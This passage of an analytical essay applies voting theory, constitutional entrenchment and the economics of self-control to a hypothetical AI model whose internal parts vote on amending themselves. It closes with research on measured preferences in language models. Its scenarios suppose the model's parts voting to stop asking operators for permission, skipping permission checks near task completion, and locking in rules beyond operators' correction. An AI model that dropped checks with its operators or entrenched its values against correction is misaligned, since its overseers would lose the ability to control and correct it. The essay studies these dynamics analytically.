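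They found that, among patient players, a state lasts unless a group with the power to leave it prefers another state that would also last. An arrangement may therefore last merely because the alternatives are unstable. The assistant's compromise is an example, since Task and Curiosity would abandon it at once if they could count on "no asking permission" to last.

This makes it risky to protect only one part. Suppose the assistant adopts a permanent rule against giving up exploration. "No asking permission" can then no longer lead to "no exploring", so Curiosity can safely vote for it, and it passes with 70% of the vote. Deference loses what it cares about because Curiosity is protected. If the assistant permanently protected both exploration and asking for permission, only the status quo and the compromise would remain, and all three amendment rules would choose the compromise.

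Under simple majority rule, even parts that look ahead can't form a consistent forecast of which options would last. Suppose they expect the compromise to last. Then "no exploring" wouldn't last, because 55% would leave it for the compromise. "No asking permission" would last, because the only option a majority prefers to it is "no exploring", which wouldn't last. But then 70% would leave the compromise for "no asking permission", so the compromise wouldn't last. Starting from either of the other options leads to the same kind of contradiction. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin avoid the problem by assuming that preferences don't form such cycles.

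### When the losing part also loses its votes

Now suppose that a part loses its votes when it opposes an amendment that passes, instead of keeping them as before. When Task and Curiosity vote to stop asking permission, Deference loses its votes. Task now holds 45 of the remaining 70 votes, or 64%, so under a simple majority it can pass "no exploring" alone. Curiosity, which helped to remove the only part that could have protected it, then loses its votes too, and the cycle ends with Task in sole control.

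Under the two-thirds rule, Task's 64% falls just short, so the assistant stops at "no asking permission". This time Curiosity survives and Deference loses. The next table gives the final state for each combination, starting from the compromise.

| Rule | One step ahead, votes kept | Foresight, votes kept | One step ahead, losers lose their votes | Foresight, losers lose their votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
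| Unanimity | Compromise | Compromise | Compromise | Compromise |
| Two thirds | "No exploring" | Compromise | "No asking permission" | "No asking permission" |
| Simple majority | Endless cycle | No consistent forecast | "No exploring" | Compromise |

The preferences and weights are the same in every column, but only unanimity always gives the same result. Which of the other rules is best for Curiosity depends on details that its designers might not have thought about. With foresight, the harsher version of majority rule protects the compromise, because Curiosity knows it couldn't win its place back.

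A weighted lottery, such as proportional-chances voting, gives minority parts less protection over time, because an amendment that removes a part needs to win the draw only once.

### Who sets the order of votes

The simple-majority cycle gives great power to whoever decides what the parts vote on and in what order. Suppose the parts vote between two of the three amendments, then between the winner and the third. The agenda-setter can get any of the three adopted by putting it last. If the compromise comes last, "no exploring" beats "no asking permission" in the first vote and then loses to the compromise. If "no asking permission" comes last, it faces the compromise and wins. If "no exploring" comes last, it faces "no asking permission" and wins.

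If the parts know the order in advance, they can vote strategically. When the compromise comes last, they can see that it would lose the final vote to "no asking permission" but beat "no exploring". The opening vote is therefore effectively between "no asking permission" and the compromise, and 70% prefer "no asking permission". Task votes that way despite ranking "no exploring" higher. The agenda-setter can still get any of the three, but has to use a different order.

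The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that when options vary continuously along more than one dimension, majority cycles almost always include every possible option. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) proved this for voters who prefer whatever is nearest to their ideal, and *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extended it to much more general preferences. An agenda-setter can therefore start from almost any option and reach almost any other through a series of majority votes, including options that every voter considers worse than the starting point.

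Suppose the assistant's parts are deciding how many hours a week it explores and how many times a day it checks with its operators. Task wants 10 hours and 10 checks, Deference wants 10 hours and 22 checks, and Curiosity wants 22 hours and 10 checks. Each part prefers settings closer to its ideal, measured by straight-line distance with an hour counting the same as a check. Any two parts form a majority. The assistant starts at 14 hours and 14 checks.

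| Vote | Hours | Checks | Task's distance from its ideal | Deference's distance | Curiosity's distance | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 14 | 14 | 5.7 | 8.9 | 8.9 | |
| 1 | 17 | 17 | 9.9 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 55% |
| 2 | 17 | 4 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 7.8 | 70% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8.5 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 75% |
| 4 | 27 | 27 | 24.0 | 17.7 | 17.7 | 55% |

After four votes, each with a clear majority, all three parts are much further from their ideals than they were at the start. In each vote, the winning pair gains a little while the third part loses a lot, and the losses add up.

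Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) explain in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* why such a path is harder to arrange than it looks. The agenda-setter has to know every voter's preferences, and voters have to support proposals they prefer only slightly, without seeing where the votes are heading. The path also has to make large swings across the space, as the one above does, so a rule that allowed only small changes at each vote would make outward movement much harder.

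Feld and colleagues measure the agenda-setter's remaining freedom with a circle called the yolk. A median line has no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side of it, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. For the assistant's three parts, it is the circle inscribed in the triangle of their ideals, with a radius of about 3.5. A winning proposal can be further from the yolk's centre than the option it replaces by at most the yolk's diameter, about 7 here. The more nearly the voters' ideals balance around one point, the smaller the yolk and the more rounds of voting an agenda-setter needs to reach an extreme. Feld and colleagues therefore expect realistic agendas to end near the centre.

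It also matters when the status quo is voted on. Parliaments in the English-speaking tradition normally vote on it last, so whatever wins must beat it directly. In the assistant's table, that would stop an agenda-setter from moving straight from the status quo to "no exploring", because only Task prefers "no exploring" to the status quo. If Task set the agenda, the most it could get in one session would be "no asking permission". But that would then become the new status quo, and "no exploring" would beat it in the next session, so a patient agenda-setter can get round the safeguard.

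Real groups seem to cycle between options much less than the theorems might suggest. Feld and Grofman, in *Partial single peakedness*, report that observers of many kinds of collective decisions have found very few cyclical majorities, though some may have gone unnoticed. McKelvey's theorem shows that a path of majority votes exists for someone determined to follow it, but most committees have no such person, and they tire of voting. An AI system that could propose amendments to itself thousands of times a day would not tire, and one part might control which proposals the others see. In Sotala's robot, for example, the parts can vote only on what reaches the shared workspace.

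### How many votes an amendment should need

Unanimity does best in the table because the table leaves out the time and effort needed to reach agreement, which the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock make central to *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine someone choosing a voting rule before knowing which decisions will come up. The more votes a decision needs, the less often the group will overrule this person, but decisions also take longer and some useful ones are never made. The best rule minimises the combined losses from being overruled and from delayed or missed decisions.

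Here is an invented example with a group of seven.

| Votes needed | Cost of being overruled | Cost of reaching agreement | Total | Total if being overruled costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 4 | 36 | 324 |
| 4 | 21 | 7 | 28 | 217 |
| 5 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 132 |
| 6 | 5 | 25 | 30 | 75 |
| 7 | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

For ordinary decisions, the best rule requires five votes out of seven. A simple majority has no special status in the theory. If being overruled does ten times as much harm, the best rule is unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock similarly distinguish everyday government decisions from those that change people's established rights, for which a person may insist on unanimity or something close to it. For example, changing how someone may use a piece of land may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours. By the same reasoning, the assistant could let a majority of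 its parts decide how to spend the day and require unanimity for any amendment that removes a part.

Agreement becomes much harder to reach near unanimity because members become harder to replace. If a decision needs five votes out of seven, the others can leave out a member who demands too much. If it needs all seven, every member can hold out for most of the gain. Under unanimity, Curiosity could reject the compromise, which is worth only one point to it, and keep the status quo until Task offered more. Task could do the same. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter, Buchanan and Tullock note that dictatorship is the best rule if one counts only the effort of deciding. An agent that puts one part in charge avoids a lot of bargaining but leaves the other parts worse off.

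In Poland–Lithuania, a rule called the liberum veto let a single deputy end a session of the parliament, the Sejm, and cancel everything it had passed. A deputy first ended a session this way in 1652, and the practice became so common that only one session passed any laws during the almost thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763. Neighbouring powers bribed deputies to block reforms that threatened their interests, which cost them little. An agent whose conflicting parts each hold a veto has the same weakness, since an outsider who can influence one part can block any amendment.

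The total harm a veto does therefore depends on what the group needs to change. The veto did Poland–Lithuania great harm, because the state needed taxes and an army while its neighbours were growing stronger. An agent whose parts are content with the compromise would hardly notice the harm until circumstances changed.

### Rules that would not vote to replace themselves

The parts can also vote on the amendment rule itself. Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a voting rule self-stable if the group, using that rule, would not vote to replace it. They argue that only self-stable constitutions will last.

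In one model, a group votes on a series of proposals that nobody knows in advance. Each member has a known chance of supporting a proposal, and wants the group's decision to match their own vote as often as possible. Suppose a group has five members who vote independently. Ann, Ben and Cat each support half of all proposals, Dan supports a third and Eve supports a fifth.

To choose between requiring two votes and requiring three, a member needs to consider only proposals with exactly two supporters, because the rules agree about all the others. When a proposal has exactly two supporters, Ann is one of them 51% of the time. She therefore slightly prefers the rule that lets such proposals pass, and so do Ben and Cat. Dan is one of the two only 30% of the time and Eve only 16%, so they prefer to require three. The same calculation for the other rules gives this result:

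| Votes needed now | Replacement that would pass | Who wants it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | Everyone |
| 4 | 3 | Everyone except Eve |
| 3 | 2 | Ann, Ben and Cat |
| 2 | 3 | Dan and Eve |
| 1 | 2 | Everyone |

If the group uses the same rule for proposals and for changing the rule, no rule lasts. Three members can lower the threshold from three to two, two members can then raise it again, and the cycle repeats. Barberà and Jackson proved that many societies have this problem, but that a self-stable constitution always exists if the group can set a separate threshold for amending the rule. Here the group could require three votes for ordinary proposals and four for changing that number. Only three members want to lower it and only Eve wants to raise it, so it would stay at three.

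Simple majority isn't self-stable for the assistant either. Suppose the parts notice the cycle and expect the assistant to spend equal time in each of the three states. The cycle is worth an average of 7.7 to Task, 4.3 to Deference and 4 to Curiosity. The compromise is worth 7 to Deference and 5 to Curiosity, so while it is in force, both would do better to keep it. Their combined 55% is enough to replace majority rule with unanimity, which freezes the compromise.

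But the same could happen at any other point in the cycle. Under "no asking permission", Task and Curiosity have 70% of the votes and would gain by freezing that option. Under "no exploring", Task and Deference have 75% and would gain by freezing that one. Whichever coalition won the last vote wants to make its victory permanent and has the votes to do it. The cycle is therefore likely to end in lock-in, and the option that gets locked in depends on when somebody first proposes a unanimity rule.

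Unanimity would then last, because reopening the cycle would need the consent of parts that gained from the freeze. Even an assistant frozen at "no exploring" would have a self-stable rule.

### Terms that a majority can't touch

Constitutions often make some terms harder to change than the rest, which lawyers call entrenchment. The United States Constitution allows most amendments if two thirds of both houses of Congress propose them and three quarters of the states ratify them. But no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent, which gives each state a veto. The smaller states had insisted on equal votes when they joined. Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000 people, still has two senators, the same number as California, with almost 40 million.

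Curiosity needs this kind of protection. The other parts can outvote it on ordinary matters but can't take away its place without its agreement. But an entrenched term is only as strong as the rule that protects it. Legal scholars have long discussed a way around such clauses that *A Fossilised Constitution?* (2004) calls the double amendment. A majority large enough to amend the constitution first repeals the clause that forbids a change, then makes the change. If the clause doesn't also forbid its own repeal, each step looks lawful.

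Suppose the assistant has already stopped asking permission and protects exploration with a clause that a two-thirds vote can repeal. Task and Deference together have 75% of the votes, so they can repeal the clause one day and adopt "no exploring" the next, which means the clause delays Curiosity's removal by one round of voting.

A delay helps somewhat because it warns Curiosity and gives it time to make an offer to one of the others. It also restores the threat that kept the compromise in place. Curiosity won't help Task overrule Deference if it can see that the clause is easy to repeal. A clause that the parts can't repeal protects Curiosity completely, but it leaves Deference exposed unless Deference has a similar clause.

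### A rule that amends itself

When Deference and Curiosity use their 55% to replace majority rule with unanimity, they do so over Task's objection. Task could argue that the new rule doesn't meet its own standard, because not every part consented to it, or that a rule can't authorise its own replacement.

The Danish jurist Alf Ross made this a famous puzzle in the philosophy of law. Suber, in *Self-Application*, sets it out with a constitution whose amending clause makes an amendment valid if, and only if, it meets a certain condition. Suppose people meet that condition and use the clause to adopt a new one with a different condition. Written as an argument, it runs as follows:

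1. An amendment is valid if and only if it meets the old condition.
2. The new clause met the old condition.
3. Therefore the new clause is valid, and an amendment is valid if and only if it meets the new condition.

The conclusion contradicts the first step. In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from consistent premises can't contradict one of them, so Ross held that the new clause can't get its authority from the old one. He concluded that every legal system must rest on an unwritten rule that nobody can amend. This rule tells people to obey the old clause until it names a successor, and then to obey the successor.

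Other writers have answered that the contradiction disappears once the rules have dates. The old clause governs amendments until the change and the new clause governs them afterwards, so nobody has to obey both at once. In the *Preface to the Print Edition* of his book on the subject, Suber instead accepts that self-amendment may be a strict contradiction, but argues that it can still be lawful because legal authority comes from social practice. Legal history shows that people have amended their amending clauses and the law has continued to function.

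People have also replaced a rule without following it. The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, required every state to agree to an amendment, but the constitution that replaced them required only nine of the thirteen states to ratify it. Suber notes in *Paradox of Self-Amendment* that the legal scholar Thomas Reed Powell argued the new constitution was not established until the last state ratified it, two years after the ninth, though few people waited that long to treat it as in force. The Polish reformers who abolished the liberum veto in 1791 used a special form of the Sejm that decided by majority, because the veto would otherwise have stopped them.

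The dated version of the rules seems enough for a program, because the old code writes the new code and hands over to it, so the two never apply at once. Ross's question returns in practice, however, when two versions of the assistant each have a claim to be the valid one. If Task keeps a copy of the old code and argues that the change to unanimity broke the rules, nothing in either version can settle the dispute, since each is valid by its own terms. The outcome depends on which version the computer keeps running, and therefore on who controls the computer. That could be one of the parts or the operators, who may want to correct the assistant themselves.

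## Bargaining between present and future selves

An agent's present and future selves can disagree even if nobody has modified it. Someone who sets an early alarm on Sunday night may switch it off on Monday morning, although nothing unexpected happened in between. The Sunday and Monday selves want different things, like two parts of a divided agent, except that they are never in control at the same time.

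Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether people who choose the best plan for spending their money over time will still follow it later if they are free to reconsider and nothing unexpected happens. He found that they generally won't, because of how they weigh future pleasures. One of his examples is drinking champagne on 26 September. If the date matters to him because it is his birthday, the champagne matters as much to him in June as in August. If the champagne counts for less only because it is far away, its weight grows as the date approaches, and he may then rank it differently against his other pleasures.

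Strotz proved that people who discount future pleasures by how far away they are will keep to their plans only if each extra day of delay reduces a pleasure's value by the same proportion. Someone who discounts this way weighs 1957 against 1958 the same way in 1956 as in 1957. Under any other pattern, the person's later choices will depart from the plan. Constantine and Patience abandoned their joint plan because they differed in patience, but Strotz's result means that one person can also abandon a plan made alone.

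Robert Strotz concluded that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals", whose interests are as hard to compare as those of different people. He imagined brothers who share the income from an estate. The oldest divides it each year, and everyone knows that he will die next. Whoever is in charge can put the estate in an irrevocable trust, or favour the brothers he likes while he still has the power.

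### How a preference reverses

Strotz suspected that people value the near future too highly compared with the distant future. Psychologists have since measured this by asking people and animals to choose between smaller rewards that come sooner and larger ones that come later. According to Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, the results roughly fit a hyperbola:

value = amount ÷ (1 + k × delay)

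The number k measures how steeply someone discounts. Value falls quickly over short delays and slowly over long ones, which psychologists call hyperbolic discounting.

Suppose k is 1 per day and someone can choose between a reward of 60 and a reward of 100 that comes a day later. The table gives the value of each reward at different times before the 60 becomes available.

| Time until the 60 is available | Value of 60 | Value of 100 a day later |
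|---|---|---|
| Ten days | 5.5 | 8.3 |
| One day | 30 | 33.3 |
| Half a day | 40 | 40 |
| None | 60 | 50 |

Until half a day before the 60 is available, the person plans to wait for the 100. After that, they want the 60. Someone who valued a reward half as much for each day of delay would prefer the 60 however far off the rewards were, so they would never plan to wait and then change their mind.

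### Commitment and consistent planning

Strotz described three ways of living with such preferences. People who don't notice the conflict keep making plans and breaking them, and he called them spendthrifts. People who do notice it can make a commitment that forces their later selves to follow the plan. If they can't commit, they can limit themselves to plans they will actually carry out, which he called consistent planning.

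An invented example uses the same formula. A prize grows each day until someone takes it.

| Day | Prize | Value on day 0 | Value on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 35 | |
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 33.3 | 50 |
| 3 | 160 | 40 | 53.3 |

On day 0, the best plan is to wait for the 160. On day 1, the 60 is available immediately and becomes the best option. The spendthrift turns down the 35 on day 0, expecting to get the 160, but takes the 60 on day 1. The consistent planner foresees this and takes the 35, because waiting would mean getting 60 tomorrow, which is worth only 30 today. Someone who could commit to waiting would get the 160, and on day 0 would pay up to 5 for the ability to commit.

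The consistent planner understands the situation better than the spendthrift but ends up with the smallest prize. Foresight alone doesn't help much, because it only lets each self predict what the next one will do. This may be why people give up money to commit themselves in advance. Strotz arranged to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it earlier.

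### Ainslie's personal rules

The psychiatrist George Ainslie proposed that people can also restrain themselves without removing any options. *Willpower with and without effort* (Ainslie, 2020) describes willpower as working while the temptation is present, needing no prior commitment and taking effort. Ainslie's explanation is that people treat today's choice as a precedent. If I have a drink tonight, I will probably drink on similar nights, so I am choosing between drinking on all of them and drinking on none. A personal rule, such as never drinking on weekdays, defines which nights count as similar.

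Suppose that every two days the person chooses between 60 now and 100 a day later. If today's choice settles all the later ones, the present self compares the total value of taking 60 every time with that of waiting for 100 every time.

| Choices in the series | Always take the 60 | Always wait for the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | 80 | 75 |
| 3 | 92 | 91.7 |
| 4 | 100.6 | 104.2 |

A person who decides one, two or three of these choices together takes the 60 each time. A person who decides four together waits for the 100. By waiting today, the present self loses 10, because the 100 is worth only 50 to it now. But it wants its successors to wait, because it values the 100 more than the 60 when both are further away. The next three waits are worth 5, 4.7 and 3.9 more to it than the next three 60s, and the total of 13.6 outweighs the 10 it loses today. Bundling doesn't change the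 choice of someone who discounts by a constant proportion, because that person prefers the same reward in every pair.

The present self would do even better by taking the 60 today while all its successors waited, which is worth 114.2. The rule therefore restrains it only if it believes that an exception today would lead to exceptions later. Here, waiting is better only if taking the 60 would lower the chance that the successors will wait by more than about 74 percentage points. If the rule covers ten choices instead of four, a drop of 35 points is enough.

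These beliefs can be self-confirming. If the person expects later selves to give in whatever happens today, giving in today is best, and later selves see a record of giving in. If the person expects them to follow today's example, waiting is best, and they see a record of waiting. The same preferences can therefore produce a lifelong habit of giving in or of waiting. Scott-Kakures (2002), reviewing Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will*, describes the will on this account as a bargaining situation among interests that exist at different times, cooperate in part and compete to survive.

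### What the experiments have tested

Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, tested whether eight rats would choose a delayed reward more often when each choice determined a series of rewards. One lever delivered 150 microlitres of sugar solution after three seconds, and the other delivered between 25 and 150 microlitres immediately. In half of the 72 sessions, each press produced one reward. In the rest, each press produced the chosen reward three times, at six-second intervals, before the rat could choose again. The rats chose the delayed reward more often when rewards came in threes, most clearly when the immediate amount was between a third and two thirds of the delayed one, where neither option was an obvious favourite.

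The rats in this experiment can't have been following a rule, because the equipment did the bundling. The result supports the claim about how value falls with delay, but it doesn't show whether anyone bundles their own choices.

In 2001, Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello gave people three versions of a repeated choice, a design described in the systematic review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*. In the free version, participants chose between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one on several occasions some time apart. In the suggested version, the experimenters told them at the first choice that it would usually predict their later ones, but they could still choose differently each time. In the forced version, the first choice decided all the others. Participants were more patient in the suggested version than in the free one, and most patient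 in the forced one. Andre Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues later used the same three conditions and found the same order.

The suggested version is the important one for Ainslie's theory, because participants were free to take the sooner reward today and wait next time. The evidence for it is weaker than for the forced version. Stein and Madden report that the suggestion had a significant effect on Kirby and Guastello's participants when the reward was food, but fell short of significance when it was money. In Hofmeyr's study, the suggestion made cigarette smokers more patient about money. Three of the four bundling experiments in the review had positive results.

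Bundling rewards might make people more patient only because people discount large sums less steeply than small ones, and a bundle of three rewards usually contains three times as much money. To rule this out, Stein and Madden kept the totals the same. They asked 252 American adults to choose between $500 sooner and $1,000 later, with both totals paid in one, three or nine instalments, and measured the delay at which each person found the two options equally attractive. This delay averaged 266 days with one payment. With instalments, the delay before the first larger payment averaged 443 days for three and 715 for nine. For someone who starts at 266 days, the hyperbolic formula predicts about 407 and 653 days, which is close. But the participants varied so much that Stein and Madden could not show statistically that the predictions and results were equivalent. The money was also hypothetical.

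Bundling seems to work on losses too. Stein, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, gave 302 smokers hypothetical choices about receiving or losing money. Bundling made them give more weight to both delayed gains and delayed losses, with a larger effect for losses. *Do people bundle sequences of choices*, an economic experiment that also measured participants' attitudes to risk, found strong support for the idea that people bundle their choices when conditions allow it.

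Some consumer research suggests the opposite. People who see today's choice between a tasty breakfast and a healthier one as the first of several similar choices may pick the tasty one more readily, because they expect to choose the healthier one later. This plan is the option worth 114.2 in the example above. Seeing a choice as part of a series therefore produces self-control only if the person also believes that today's choice will influence the later ones. The experiments provide little evidence about how people come to believe this outside a laboratory.

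In *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining*, a chapter of *Breakdown of Will*, Ainslie (2012) acknowledges that his hypothesis goes beyond both documented fact and common sense. He notes that people experience themselves as basically one person, and he finds it surprising that so few have noticed bundling if it is central to how they form intentions.

### Reputation with oneself

In 2004 the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole offered a reason why today's choice should matter to later selves. They assume that people don't know exactly how strong their will is. People also forget how strong a past craving felt, but they remember what they did about it. They therefore judge their willpower by their past choices, and a lapse makes them less confident that they can resist next time. If they are not confident enough, they see no point in trying.

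In an invented example, strong-willed people resist a craving nine times out of ten, and weak-willed people three times out of ten. Someone on a diet starts out 50% sure of being strong-willed, and thinks dieting is worth the effort only if this confidence stays above 40%. If they resist the first craving, their confidence rises to 75%. If they give in, it falls to 12.5% and they abandon the diet. Resisting the next two cravings would raise it back to 56%, but after quitting they never get that evidence.

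This provides the link that Ainslie's account needs. The present self resists temptation partly because giving in would be evidence of a weak will, which would discourage its future selves and leave it worse off. The theory also predicts that outside constraints can leave a person with less self-control once they end, because someone who avoids cake only because a friend has locked the kitchen learns nothing about their own will.

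The mechanism depends on imperfect memory. If the dieter could recall exactly how strong each craving had been, a lapse under an extraordinary craving would do little damage to their confidence. An AI system with a complete record of its own reasons might be able to distinguish such lapses from ordinary ones, and would then risk less by making a single exception.

### Rigidity, excuses and collapse

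The force that makes a rule work can also make it too strict. In the example of the choice made every two days, suppose that today, just this once, the immediate reward is 110 instead of 60. It is now both larger and sooner than the 100 that comes tomorrow, so any sensible planner would take it. But if one exception would end the rule for good, refusing the 110 protects everything the rule will bring later, though the present self gives up 60 in present value. Once the rule covers 54 or more choices, or about three and a half months, those later benefits are worth more than the 60, and the person turns down the better reward to preserve the rule.

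Bénabou and Tirole attribute some compulsive behaviour, including miserliness, workaholism and anorexia, to people's doubts about their own will. In their account, such people may cling to a rigid rule because they expect to see any exception, however reasonable, as weakness. They trust themselves too little to make exceptions, though to others they seem to have too much self-control.

A person can avoid that drawback by allowing exceptions, but the present self can exploit them. If later selves will agree that a birthday doesn't count, the birthday self can take the 60 and still expect them to wait. Every self therefore has an incentive to find something special about today. Rules with clear boundaries resist this better. "No alcohol" leaves less room for argument than "only a little alcohol", even if a little would do no harm. Bénabou and Tirole add that people can protect their confidence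 by forgetting lapses or explaining them away, and that this weakens the rule, because a forgotten choice can't serve as a precedent.

After a rule fails, it may collapse altogether. Someone who has kept it for a year can believe that today's choice decides the future. After several lapses, they may think that later selves will probably give in anyway, and that one more lapse would lower the chance of their waiting by only 20 percentage points. If the rule covers ten choices, the drop must be 35 points to make waiting worthwhile, so they give in, which makes the next self more pessimistic. Ainslie suggested that people sometimes limit the damage by giving up on the rule in one kind of situation, so that lapses there no longer count against it elsewhere. If the person is seen as made of parts, this is a settlement that gives one interest control over that kind of situation.

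### Whether this is really a bargain

The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that successive selves can't bargain. Farmers who share their harvests expect to deal with each other again, but Monday's self is gone by the time Tuesday's self acts. Tuesday's self therefore can't repay Monday's self for its restraint or punish it for its indulgence.

Bratman also questioned the idea of a precedent. If I am the kind of person who gives in, taking the 60 today may be a sign that I will take it again, but it isn't obvious that refusing it would change what kind of person I am. It is a mistake to act only to avoid a bad sign when the act doesn't change what it is a sign of. Bratman preferred to explain self-control through plans. A person who has settled on a plan has a reason to keep to it if they would regret abandoning it at the end. This also covers a temptation that comes only once, where there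 is no series of choices to protect.

Ainslie accepted that a later self can't retaliate, but replied that the present self faces a similar danger, because its lapse makes later lapses more likely and it cares now about what happens later. He compared successive selves to members of an audience who take turns choosing between a dollar for themselves and ten cents for everyone in the room, including themselves. Each member chooses only once, so no later member can reward or punish an earlier one. Yet a member who expects at least ten later members to copy their choice earns more by choosing the ten cents. If twenty members are still to come and all of them copy that choice, the member earns $2.10 instead of a dollar.

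The reply succeeds in showing that cooperation doesn't require repayment. The present self benefits at the moment of choosing, from the future it can then expect. But this relationship is weaker than a bargain. No self makes an offer that another accepts, and later selves owe nothing to earlier ones. Tuesday's self has no reason to honour the restraint of Monday's self except its own interest in Wednesday. The arrangement is closer to a convention that each self follows because it expects the next to follow it too.

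Bratman's doubt about precedents is harder to answer in general, because the answer depends on whether later selves respond to past choices. Bénabou and Tirole describe people who do, since they judge their own willpower by what they did before. Someone who already knew their willpower perfectly would learn nothing from their past choices, so a rule based on reputation would not influence them. The experiments with suggested bundling fit the view that people respond to the thought of a precedent, but they don't show that a participant's first choice caused the later ones.

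Power is also unequal between the selves. Later selves can break any rule they inherit, but earlier selves can spend the money, sign the contract or rewrite the agent before the later ones exist.

### Rules that successors can break and amendments they can't

An agent that can modify itself doesn't have to rely on precedent. Strotz's distinction between a reward's distance from the present and its calendar date suggests one change it might make. Today the agent gives a reward of 60 ten days away a weight of 1/11, and a reward of 100 eleven days away a weight of 1/12. It could attach those weights permanently to the two dates. On the tenth day, it would still value the 60 at 5.5 and the 100 at 8.3, so it would wait for the 100.

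According to the argument for goal preservation, every self has a reason to impose its own weights on its successors, which would otherwise judge by different ones. The first self able to do this sets the weights for all later selves. The change is not a compromise between them, because the later selves would have preferred to favour themselves and no longer can. The agent becomes steadily more patient, and by the hundredth day it gives the next day almost as much weight as the present one.

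A self that writes the amendment will tend to exempt itself. If it can bind either all four choices in the series or only the last three, it will bind the last three, take the 60 and get its 114.2. Strotz noticed this in ordinary resolutions, which people often plan to start next week. He mentioned that the United States Army used to offer volunteers leave starting on the day they enlisted, which appealed to people who wanted army life but not immediately.

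Binding later selves is risky if the world might change, and Strotz thought this explained why people don't commit themselves more often. Suppose the present self expects the next three selves to take the 60. Their three rewards are worth 40.6 to it today, against 54.2 if they all wait, so a commitment to wait gains 13.6. But if the delayed reward disappears, the selves that can't change course get nothing, so the commitment is worth making only if the chance of that is less than about 25%. Under a personal rule, the later selves could see that the reward had gone and take the 60, although they could also invent reasons to believe it had gone.

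Strotz was more willing to trust commitments that take effect later. He thought people judge well between two distant dates, and he would have let them bind themselves if the restriction began a couple of years ahead. He worried about commitments that give up future welfare for a present gain, such as selling oneself into bondage. He noted that many contracts of that kind are unenforceable under common law, and compared the problem to the question of whether a people may vote itself into a dictatorship.

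Delaying an amendment could make it safer and still useful. In the example, every self more than half a day away from the first temptation prefers to wait for the 100. The agent could therefore adopt the amendment well in advance and let its later selves cancel it until the day before it takes effect. None of them would want to cancel just because of temptation, but any of them could cancel if it learned that the 100 was no longer coming.

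The assistant with three parts could face the same choice. Suppose it wants to keep making its permission checks, but tends to skip them when a task is nearly finished because Task's reward is then very close. Under a personal rule, it would treat every skipped check as a precedent. The rule might last for years or collapse after one lapse, and any version of the assistant could end it. An amendment that removed the ability to skip checks would prevent such lapses, but it would also remain in force if the operators became impossible to reach and every later version had good reason to want the ability back.

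## Conflicting values in language models: what has been measured

Unlike the assistant in the example, language models (the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude) have no visible list of parts. Researchers can look for signs of parts by asking a model to choose between outcomes thousands of times and checking its choices for a pattern. If a single scale fits all the choices, the model behaves like the unified agent in Omohundro's argument. If the choices conflict in a regular way, the model may have something like parts.

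### One scale for all of a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers showed each pair in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first. They then fitted a scale on which every outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which represents how much its utility shifts from one answer to the next:

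chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ turns the number in brackets into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%.

This scale predicted the choices of large models better than those of small ones. In the largest models, the chance that preferences among three randomly picked outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, as an expected-utility maximiser does. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

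Some of the fitted values were ones no developer would have chosen. On the scale for OpenAI's GPT-4o, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and other sums up to five years later closely fit a hyperbolic discount curve. Strotz showed that an agent that discounts this way will abandon its own plans, so a model could have a single scale of values at each moment and still have preferences that conflict with its later ones. However, GPT-4o was only answering one-off questions, so it had no plan to abandon.

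Critics in online discussions found that the results depended on the wording. When one reworded the question about saving lives, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. A co-author of the paper agreed that the models had no single utility function across contexts, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates between lives much closer to one to one. Omohundro's argument assumes goals that stay the same across situations. A model whose preferences change with the phrasing of a question has a much less definite set of goals to protect.

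### Noise or several rankings

Fitting one scale means treating every inconsistency as noise. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether noise was enough to explain the inconsistencies. They used seven open-weight models and four lists of 50 items, or 1,225 pairs per list. Two lists called for judgement, one about which of two jokes is funnier and the other about which of two people a runaway car should hit. The other two were factual and covered the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes.

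Their test relies on a rule that any single ranking with uniform noise must obey. Suppose the assistant answered each question by picking one part at random, with probability equal to its weight, and letting that part choose. It would pick "no asking permission" over the compromise 70% of the time, and "no exploring" over "no asking permission" 75% of the time. If these answers came from one noisy ranking, it would have to pick "no exploring" over the compromise at least 75% of the time, because that gap would be the largest of the three. It would do so only 45% of the time, because only Task prefers "no exploring" to the compromise.

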